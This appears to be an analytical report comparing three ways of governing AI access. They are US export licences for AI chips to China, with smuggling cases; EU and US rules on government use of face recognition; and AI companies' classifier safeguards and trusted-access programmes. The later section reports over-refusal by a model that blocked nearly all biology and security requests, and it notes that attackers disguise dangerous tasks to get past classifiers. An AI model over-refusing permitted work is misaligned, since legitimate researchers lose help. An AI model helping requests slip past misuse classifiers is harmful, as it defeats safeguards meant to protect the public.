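BIS has also tried giving users standing approval. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips in China with American equipment, and under the 2022 rules their factories would have needed a licence for each shipment. In October 2023 BIS approved the factories as "validated end users" with no expiry date, so the companies could bring in approved tools and spare parts without applying for licences.

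In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or technology upgrades. The new administration thought the standing approval had not restricted these firmly enough. BIS estimated that the change would add 1,000 licence applications a year.

At the end of December the government compromised and gave each company a licence covering its equipment for 2026. Each company lists what it expects to need, and officials review the list once a year. This lets BIS look at the factories each year without handling a thousand separate applications. But a company deciding whether to spend billions on a factory that should last 20 years would want more than 12 months of certainty. That uncertainty may suit the government if its main aim is to stop the factories from growing.

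### The workload at BIS

Licences for AI chips are a small part of BIS's work. In the 2023 fiscal year it handled 37,943 applications of all kinds, took 38 days on average and denied 2% of them. These figures, still the latest published when Reuters reported on the office in August 2025, imply that roughly 4,000 applications were open on a typical day. The denial rate does not count companies that did not apply because they expected a refusal.

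The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had fewer than 600 staff to review licence applications, write the rules and investigate violations. By August 2025 thousands of applications had stalled, according to Reuters, which quoted an official who said the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years. Staff had left, and the office had become slow to answer exporters. The backlog delayed many exports besides chips, including sales to countries that nobody considered a threat.

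In these conditions, 1,000 more applications matter more than the 2.6% increase suggests, because the queueing model shows that an office with no spare time falls behind quickly. The H200 rule would add only 100 applications, an increase of less than 0.3%, but they are harder to review. When political leaders want quick answers on chips for Tencent, other applications, such as those for laboratory equipment, take longer.

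The office also had to monitor what happened after the sale. As late as 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, and inspecting a buyer in China requires the Chinese government's cooperation. The H200 licences therefore depended heavily on exporters' and buyers' own certifications.

### Smuggling and what the licence files revealed

In most known smuggling cases, BIS had no application to review. The first sale needed no licence, because the buyer was in the United States or a country such as Malaysia.

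On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, probably about 5,000 of them. According to prosecutors, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and falsely described the goods on the shipping papers. Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

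In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that used a company registered as an estate agent to send 400 A100 chips to China through Southeast Asia. Police in Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million.

In a much larger case in March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, alleging that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers and that many had gone on to China. Prosecutors said the group had filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to show to inspectors. If that is true, an inspector who only counted servers at the buyer's address would not have noticed that any were missing.

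The number of AI chips smuggled into China is unknown, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that it was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That central estimate is very uncertain, but it is higher than the likely number of H200s in Nvidia's licensed sales for the third quarter of 2026. China may therefore have obtained more chips through smuggling in one year than through licensed sales in another.

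The licence files that Mast published contain some signs of possible smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that Nvidia's applications proposed to supply Chinese companies through possible smuggling fronts. J News Network reported that three such firms appeared on several applications and that press reports had raised questions about them. This doesn't prove smuggling, and a smuggler would have reason to avoid being named in an application. Still, officials could see from the files that the same intermediary was involved in several deals, and they could have asked about it before any chips moved. Under a blanket permission, BIS would have had to find that pattern in customs records.

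The files do not show whether a chip stayed where the buyer said it would. The January rule requires a description of the buyer's security before the sale, and the laboratory tests the chip before export. Neither step would detect a buyer who resold the chips a month later.

BIS has also tried to learn about past violations by asking companies to report them. At the July hearing, Republican Bill Huizenga criticised the May 31 guidance on Blackwell chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have obtained through a loophole. Kessler said companies without licences should report the violation themselves, but Huizenga wanted BIS to say plainly that they could not keep the chips. Letting companies keep the chips would make them more willing to report violations, but it would also give them little reason to stop buying.

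### The case for refusing and the case for selling

Supporters of refusing licences argue that computing power is one of the few things China's AI developers lack, and that the United States can't control how they use it. At a hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that more American chips could speed up China's AI and military plans, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). In a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement about a different bill, Mast said that AI chips already shape the fighting in Ukraine and Iran and decisions about how nuclear weapons are used.

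In the cost model, these are arguments that h is very large and that a mistaken approval cannot be reversed. They also suggest that y, the share of harmful uses that reviewers let through, is high. A chip that Tencent uses for video games can be used to train a military model the next day, and US officials would not know. If reviewers cannot tell harmful buyers from harmless ones, case-by-case review gives a false sense of control, and the choice is whether to sell at all.

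Kessler argued that the January rule would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" by allowing sales of the H200 under controlled conditions. Huang had made the same case for years, arguing that if Chinese developers could not buy Nvidia's chips, they would write their software for chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, which would then have the sales to improve their products and compete abroad. The H200 was also no longer Nvidia's best chip when the sales began, so American companies would keep their lead.

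The dispute is largely about whether selling chips to China slows its effort to make its own. Beijing appears to think it does. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. That supports Huang's view that sales would have kept China dependent. It also means that an American licence cannot create that dependence, because China can refuse the imports, as it did with most of these chips. The customers most willing to buy are the ones with the best plans for using the computing power.

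Commercial interests affect both the policy and the debate over it. Nvidia wanted the revenue, and the government arranged to collect 25% of it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip" in negotiations with China. He noted that BIS had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek. Applicants and critics cannot tell whether a decision reflects the buyer's risk or the state of trade talks.

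Members of Congress from both parties have tried to take some decisions away from BIS. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January for Mast's bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which would require licences for certain chips, despite a prominent opponent in the White House. According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), the bill would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries. The committee added a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. The bill would therefore combine a temporary blanket ban on the best chips with a second review of the others by politicians, who have less technical knowledge than BIS but are not trying to close a trade deal.

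The committee also approved the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, it would have required exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. Location checks would address the weakness smugglers exploit most, which is that BIS cannot keep track of chips after they are sold. The checks would not help with the hundreds of thousands of chips already abroad. They also would not show who was using a chip over the internet, so a data centre in Malaysia could pass every check while working for a customer in Beijing.

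## Government uses: authorised face recognition in the European Union and agency waivers in the United States

When a police force or government department uses AI on the public, the state is both the user and the rule-maker. The European Union therefore requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each police use of live face recognition in public places. In the United States, federal agencies decide for themselves which of their AI uses need safeguards, and may waive them for a particular use.

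### The European ban and its exceptions

The EU AI Act's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* covers "real-time remote biometric identification" by police. This usually means cameras that scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with stored photographs, fast enough for officers to act on a match. The Act bans it in places open to the public unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

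- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

The ban took effect on February 2, 2025. Its exceptions apply only in member states that choose to use them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. A country that does nothing keeps a complete ban.

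Denmark and Ireland have long-standing opt-outs from EU policy on policing and justice, so the ban on police use does not bind Denmark and binds Ireland only in part. According to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, this part of the Act rests on the EU's powers over data protection, while most of the other prohibitions rest on its powers over the single market.

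### One missing child

Suppose a nine-year-old girl disappears from a railway station at 4 p.m. on a Friday, and the police want to use face recognition on the station's cameras to find her.

An EU country must have a law that allows live face recognition in searches for missing people before a judge can approve its use, however urgent the search is. The country must send the law to the European Commission within 30 days of adopting it.

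The police also need a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out whom the system will affect, how it could harm them and how the police will limit that harm. They must register the system in a non-public section of an EU database, though in an emergency they may do so afterwards. The Act has no similar exception for the assessment, so a force that starts writing one when the girl disappears is probably too late.

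The police then apply to a judge, or to an independent authority whose decisions bind them. The approval must be "express and specific", according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory text, so a general approval for the year would not be enough. In the application, the police have to weigh what might happen to the girl without the search against the effects on everyone else the cameras scan. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, so they could not add a list of wanted shoplifters. The judge must also limit the search to the time, places and people that are strictly necessary, so an order might cover the station and the next two stops on the line until midnight on Sunday.

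If there is no time to get approval first, officers may start using face recognition at once and apply within 24 hours, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the European research project TAILOR. The EU AI Act's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation* limits this to cases where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". Police will find that harder to show in a country where a judge can be reached by phone at weekends.

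If the judge refuses on Saturday, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. But if the cameras found the girl at 6 p.m. on Friday, the refusal changes nothing important. A refusal would matter more if officers had used the emergency exception to find a suspect, because they might have arrested someone before the judge rejected their reasons.

The Act also forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. If the system picks out a girl walking with a man, an officer has to check who they are before the police act against anyone.

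Afterwards, the police notify the national data protection authority and the authority that enforces the AI Act, leaving out sensitive operational details. Those authorities send the Commission annual reports that include the number and outcomes of judges' decisions, and the Commission publishes combined figures. The public should therefore learn how many searches judges approved and refused, without learning about individual searches.

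In the cost model, the 24-hour rule prevents most of the harm from delay in the cases where that harm would be greatest. However, a judge who disagrees with a search can only stop it after it has begun.

### Which countries allow it

Nobody appears to have published a complete list of the countries that use the exceptions, or an EU-wide count of authorisations. Member states must send their laws to the Commission, but the Act does not require the Commission to publish them together.

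In an early example, the German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024 and began using live face recognition on cameras around Frankfurt's main railway station in July 2025. With a judge's order, police there may use it to look for missing people, victims of crimes such as trafficking, and people who pose a terrorist threat. Sweden's government has also sought a law that would let police use the exceptions.

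In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition for minor offences, including attending a banned march, just as the government was trying to stop the Budapest Pride parade. None of the exceptions to the Act's ban covers that offence. But the ban applies only to identification in real time, and Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute for comparison. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and other groups argued that the comparison was quick enough to count as real time.

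The dispute matters because police who search recorded footage face lighter rules. From December 2027 they will generally need approval too, but they can request it up to 48 hours after starting, without showing urgency, and will not need it for the first identification of a suspect from facts linked to the crime. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, to stop police from avoiding the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify how long a delay must be to fall outside the definition.

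### Too much permission, or too little

Civil liberties groups, including the European Digital Rights network, campaigned for a complete ban. The European Parliament supported one in June 2023 but gave it up in negotiations with member states that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The main objection is that the cameras must scan everyone to find one person. If 50,000 people pass through the station that weekend, the police scan all of them to look for the one girl named in the judge's order. Judges can shorten the search, but they normally hear only from the police, and few would refuse to help find a missing child.

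Critics also worry that a city that has bought cameras to find missing children will want to use them for other things. A judge can do little about this if parliament changes the law, although the EU's list of purposes limits what parliament may allow. The Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions, described in Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, are not binding, so disputes like the one in Hungary may have to go to court.

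Police who want to use the technology more widely can point to London, where a senior officer authorises each operation and British law does not require a judge's approval. The Metropolitan Police reported more than 900 arrests linked to live face recognition in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts from about three million scanned faces. Police could not have made many of those arrests this way under the EU rules, which do not allow live face recognition for ordinary theft or a missed court date, or searches for thousands of people at once.

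The arrests are evidence that b, the value of a good use, can be large, but they do not show how many of the suspects police would have found anyway. The false alerts are only indirect evidence about the search for the missing child, because searching for one face gives the system far fewer chances to make a false match than searching for thousands does. The bigger risk is that the system misses her, since face recognition tends to be less accurate for children and the police may have only an old school photograph.

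### American agencies decide for themselves

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current American rules. Vought issued the memorandum, M-25-21, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and directs agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses.

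A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to presume that uses in 15 categories are high-impact. The categories include medical diagnosis, decisions about benefits, hiring federal staff, and face recognition by law enforcement.

Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its effects, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep people in a position to intervene, offer a human review or appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to do this for systems they already used, and then had to stop using any that did not comply.

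There are several ways out:

| Way out | Who decides | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of one or more safeguards | The chief AI officer, who may not delegate the decision | Show in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work; tell OMB within 30 days; renew the waiver every year |
| Determination that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition | "An appropriate agency official" | Notify the chief AI officer in writing; give OMB the reasons if it asks |
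| Pilot | The chief AI officer | Limit its scale and duration; let people opt out when possible; apply the safeguards where practicable |

A determination removes all the safeguards, whereas a waiver might remove only one, such as independent review. Yet a determination is easier to get, since a more junior official can make it and it needs no yearly renewal. An agency that finds the safeguards inconvenient therefore has a reason to argue that its system falls outside the definition instead of asking for a waiver.

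Vought asks each chief AI officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals as well as decide on waivers. That officer knows the system better than an outside judge would, and can probably decide sooner. But the agency benefits from the AI, while many of the system's mistakes harm the public. The chief AI officer can at least overrule another official's determination.

M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of every waiver and determination, with reasons. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to publish the waiver summaries but set no separate deadline for determinations. It also told agencies not to leave a use off the public list merely to avoid embarrassment.

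### What the inventories show

US agencies publish lists of their AI uses every year. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to take part, and the lists leave out national security systems and most research.

The 2024 lists came out under the Biden administration's rules, which required similar safeguards for uses that affected rights or safety. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) counted 1,757 uses in December 2024, of which 227 affected rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1 to put the safeguards in place, but according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), 206 of the 227 uses, or 91%, received extensions of up to a year. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for reducing new risks and for impact assessments.

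Agencies had to ask OMB for an extension. OMB considered why the agency had missed the deadline, how it would limit the risks in the meantime, and which public services would stop if the AI had to go offline. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024) reported 29 deployed uses that affected rights or safety. Of these, 24 complied and five got extensions, and its chief AI officer granted no waivers. M-25-21 has no equivalent procedure for asking OMB for more time.

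OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), updated January 23, 2025, lists 2,133 uses, 351 of which affect rights or safety. The whole increase since December comes from four agencies that were missing then. The Justice Department alone added 124 uses that affect rights or safety, so the figure of 206 extensions leaves out one of the largest users of AI in law enforcement.

The 2025 inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, 69% more than the January figure. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the growth as 105% because it compares the new total with the incomplete December figure. The space agency NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the 69% increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that the agency had started to report research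 projects and had not greatly changed its use of AI (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

| Agency | 2024: affecting rights or safety, of all uses | 2025: high-impact, of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 | 215 of 367 |
| Justice | 124 of 240 | 114 of 314 |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 | 55 of 238 |
| Energy | 3 of 79 | 29 of 340 |
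| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 | 2 of 447 |
| NASA | 0 of 18 | 1 of 425 |
| All agencies | 351 of 2,133 | 445 of 3,611 |

The 2025 column comes from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulated OMB's file. The share of use cases classed as high-impact fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, partly because NASA's research projects increased the total.

Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. These were about one in five of the 555 uses they had to consider, including the 445. Some of these decisions were surely right, since the categories presumed to be high-impact are broad.

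AI Analytics also found that agencies had left each question about safeguards blank for about 71% of the high-impact uses. That figure overstates poor reporting, because OMB required answers only for fully deployed systems, and many of the 445 were still in development or pilots. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed systems and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. This is a better measure of poor reporting, although agencies still had until April to put the safeguards in place, so a blank answer did not prove that a safeguard was missing.

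### After the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3, 2026 ("AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready"). The Department of Veterans Affairs had answered every safeguard question for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies. It had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped every use that fell short. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

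FedScoop found hardly any waivers. It described one, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had waived the independent review even though it classed the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

Agencies may have issued almost no waivers because they found the safeguards manageable. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. But agencies could avoid the safeguards more easily by reclassifying a use as not high-impact, as the Energy Department did with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and the Environmental Protection Agency did with a records management system. These look like reasonable corrections, since office software rarely makes decisions about members of the public. They also ended the agencies' duties under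 the memo for those systems, so the waiver count is a poor measure of how often agencies avoid the safeguards.

The Department of Homeland Security posted its update in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version:

- Customs and Border Protection reclassified an app that travellers use to prove their identity as not high-impact. It gave no reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards.
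- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that reads and analyses number plates back to a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It also deleted the safeguard answers, all of which had read "in progress".
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The January list had placed it in development.
- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while awaiting a decision.
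- The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards.

Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, complained that the decisions that most needed explaining were explained the least. The changes are visible only because the department publishes its list and somebody compared two versions of it. An agency that had classed the tools as low-risk from the start would have attracted less attention.

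Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within the government but independently of their management, may provide a stronger check. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general said it needed better classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Unlike a judge in the EU, an inspector general normally reviews a system after the agency has started using it.

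### The "principal basis" test

The Biden-era rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The narrower principal-basis test lets an agency argue that a person made the decision and the AI only helped. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for one.

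The new wording has so far had a moderate effect on existing uses. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories and found that agencies kept 175 of the earlier flagged uses in the high-impact class and downgraded 32, including nine used in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. Eight other uses moved into the high-impact class. Under the old rules, Just Security had criticised the Department of Homeland Security for similar reasoning. The department had decided that some uses did not affect rights because a person reviewed the output. Just Security objected that people tend to defer to software and that the output may feed into a prosecution.

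Hiring shows how much the high-impact test can exclude. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the federal government, advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. Its chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, strongly affecting who gets a job, without any of the safeguards required for high-impact AI.

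Suppose 500 people apply for a post, the AI recommends 20, and an official studies those 20 carefully. The official then has an independent reason for hiring the winner, but not for rejecting the other 480 unless the official also reads their files, which would save no time. Agencies could follow OPM's wording closely and still reject most applicants based only on the software's output. A forensic accountant who looks only at the invoices a model has flagged faces the same problem.

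OPM also has reason to worry that agencies might avoid useful software because they assume the safeguards are too much trouble. But OPM itself reminded agencies that a high-impact label does not stop them from using a tool. It could have reduced the burden by writing one impact assessment for the common hiring tools and letting every agency reuse it.

### The same camera under both systems

Under M-25-21, an American federal agency that wanted to use live face recognition to find a missing girl would have to treat the system as presumptively high-impact. It would test the system and assess its effects once, and could then search for any number of people without going to a judge. This takes much less work than applying to a court for each search, especially for an agency that runs hundreds. But nobody outside the agency would ask whether a particular search was necessary or how long it should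 last. M-25-21 also does not apply to state and local police, who handle most missing-child cases.

Federal officers already use face recognition on the street and at the border, and Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported extensive use by ICE and Customs and Border Protection. With an app called Mobile Fortify, agents photograph a person and match the face against a database. The Department of Homeland Security lists the app as high-impact, so the safeguards apply to the app as a whole, and agents do not need approval for each photograph. The EU's ban might not cover such an app. It applies to "remote" identification, typically at a distance and without the person's active involvement, and lawyers could argue about whether a photograph taken during a police stop qualifies.

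The American inventories give the public more detail about individual systems. Anyone can look up Mobile Fortify and find its purpose and the safeguards the agency says it has. The EU keeps its register of police systems closed, and its annual reports will give only totals. But those totals should include refusals, which would show whether judges simply approve whatever police request. The American inventories do not show how often officers used a system or how often it was wrong.

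The two systems also differ in what happens when an agency breaks the rules. In the EU, police who use live face recognition without approval break a law, and national courts can rule on the violation, although each country decides whether its authorities can fine a public body. M-25-21 is a White House instruction to its own agencies, and Vought states that the memo creates no rights for the public. A person whom ICE wrongly identifies may be able to sue on other grounds, but probably not over a skipped impact assessment.

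## AI companies' own rules: blocked uses, access by application, and limits in contracts

Companies that make the most capable AI models can enforce their rules more closely than any court or export office, because customers' requests pass through computers that they or their cloud partners control. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names with different rules. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2, which sends many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same model with safeguards adjusted for customers the company has vetted.

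### What happens to a flagged request

Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable and what it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most applications a flagged cybersecurity request goes to the older model Opus 4.8 and a flagged biology request goes to Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, so someone whose harmless request is flagged by mistake usually loses only the difference between the two models' answers.

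The classifiers flag a lot of harmless work, partly because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. The wording of a request also may not show whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. It adds that skilled attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

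When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the first Fable model, in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all use of it for biology. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but estimated that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic accepted a blanket ban on one subject so that it could permit general use of the model for everything else.

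Security researchers complained immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, SC Media reported. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports similar results from independent testers: Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, while Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back in about 8% of a broader set of tasks. Fable returned after the export-control shutdown with a new classifier, which Anthropic conceded flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

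Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. In August it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests, mostly because Fable could now answer questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, so the change did little for professional biologists. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect the new version's cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt them about 60% less often per session. Part of that drop came from changing the rules rather than from better detection, because the company now lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities. Fable still hands over requests to do penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) or write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

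How much performance the safeguards still take away depends on the work. On one general coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, which doesn't have the same interruptions, scored 60.9%. On a benchmark of scientific research, Fable 5.2 trails Mythos 5.2 by only 0.7 points. These averages hide the effect on the people who lose most. A virologist may be unable to get Fable's help with any important work, even though a programmer may never notice the safeguards.

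### Applying for Mythos

People whose work the safeguards block can apply to one of two programmes, for cybersecurity or for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
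| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Independent researchers with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, although Mythos's product page refers to vetted organisations. They apply by describing their work and proving their identity with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie.

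Suppose a six-person company that tests hospitals' computer systems for weaknesses wants Red Team Access. An established firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year and publish information about its services. It must also employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. If the company opened three months ago, it would need to earn a credential first, however good its testers.

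The firm must also attest that it meets a list of security controls, including background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. These controls matter because a thief who took over an approved account would get the same access as the firm.

Approval covers work on the firm's own systems, so a company that tests other organisations' systems needs a second approval to serve the hospitals, and a separate one for each service it offers. Its staff may run the model and give a hospital a report they have reviewed, but the hospital may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic has begun accepting applications for some defensive products that don't give customers direct access to the model, but not for products that let customers instruct it. The programme therefore approves users for most purposes, but approves particular uses when the capability might pass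 to someone else.

Anthropic forbids some acts at all levels, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. By default, it keeps prompts and answers for 30 days to detect misuse, and people may review what its automated systems flag. Some organisations are already exempt from this storage, and the company is preparing a system that would keep the data on a customer's own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

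*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a paper on biosecurity, explains why such a programme needs both vetting and monitoring. It borrows from banks, which identify customers when they open an account and then watch for suspicious transactions. Checking identity alone would miss a user who gradually turns to harmful work, and monitoring anonymous accounts would not show whom to hold responsible. The paper proposes relying on universities and laboratories, which already vet their staff and review the safety and ethics of their research. That saves work but leaves scientists outside such institutions with nobody to vouch for them.

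#### Waiting and refusal

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* promised a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. The later version sets targets by level and says that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower level receive it while they wait, so the delay matters much less to a defender who only occasionally needs to write an exploit. This helps the hospital testers less, because their main work is at the higher level.

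The October version also lists reasons for refusal. Anthropic may be unable to confirm an applicant's identity, or may worry that a government could compel the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A refused applicant may reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but the programme's instructions describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

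Biologists waited longer for access than security teams did. In August, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants. Scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2. The government also helps review every organisation that seeks Specialized Access, although no law sets out what applicants must prove.

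Anthropic learns much more from its users than the courts learn from experts. It sees what people applied for, what they asked the model, and which requests its classifiers blocked. It can compare the three and correct a rule within weeks, as it did with biology. Outsiders see only the figures it publishes, which leave out how many applicants it refused and how many approved users it later removed.

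### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI opened a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed still fewer restrictions could ask for an invitation. In April it added levels of access and announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. These figures were the planned scale, not the number of approvals.

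Users at the highest levels could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model trained to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. The company warned that customers who did not let it see their usage might face limits on such models. It also said it wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who deserved access.

The two companies' programmes have grown more alike, but their difference in emphasis matters to applicants. An identity check is quick and predictable, but a criminal with a genuine passport may pass it. At its higher levels, Anthropic asks for evidence of past work, which is harder to fake but also harder for newcomers to produce.

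OpenAI's rules for biology resemble Anthropic's more closely. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, and acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI says applicants for its trusted access for biology must show who they are, that they are authorised to apply for their organisation, and that the proposed research fits the institution's mission. The last condition would help to catch someone using a stolen identity, but it might also make access harder for an honest scientist who is starting work in a new field.

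Both companies have a commercial interest in whom they admit. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also need access to models. Anthropic sells its own vulnerability scanner, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. A rival that wants to offer customers direct use of the same model cannot yet apply to do so. Anthropic may have good safety reasons for this, since it cannot vet a rival's customers, but a public licensing office would not be selling a competing product.

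### Leaving the material out of training

Trusted access works only while the company controls the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer does not see who is using a copy or what they ask, and cannot switch it off. It can write conditions into a licence, but it would have to discover breaches some other way. American officials have the same problem with exported chips, except that a file costs almost nothing to copy.

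The Chinese company Moonshot therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the model's weights on November 4, 2026. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

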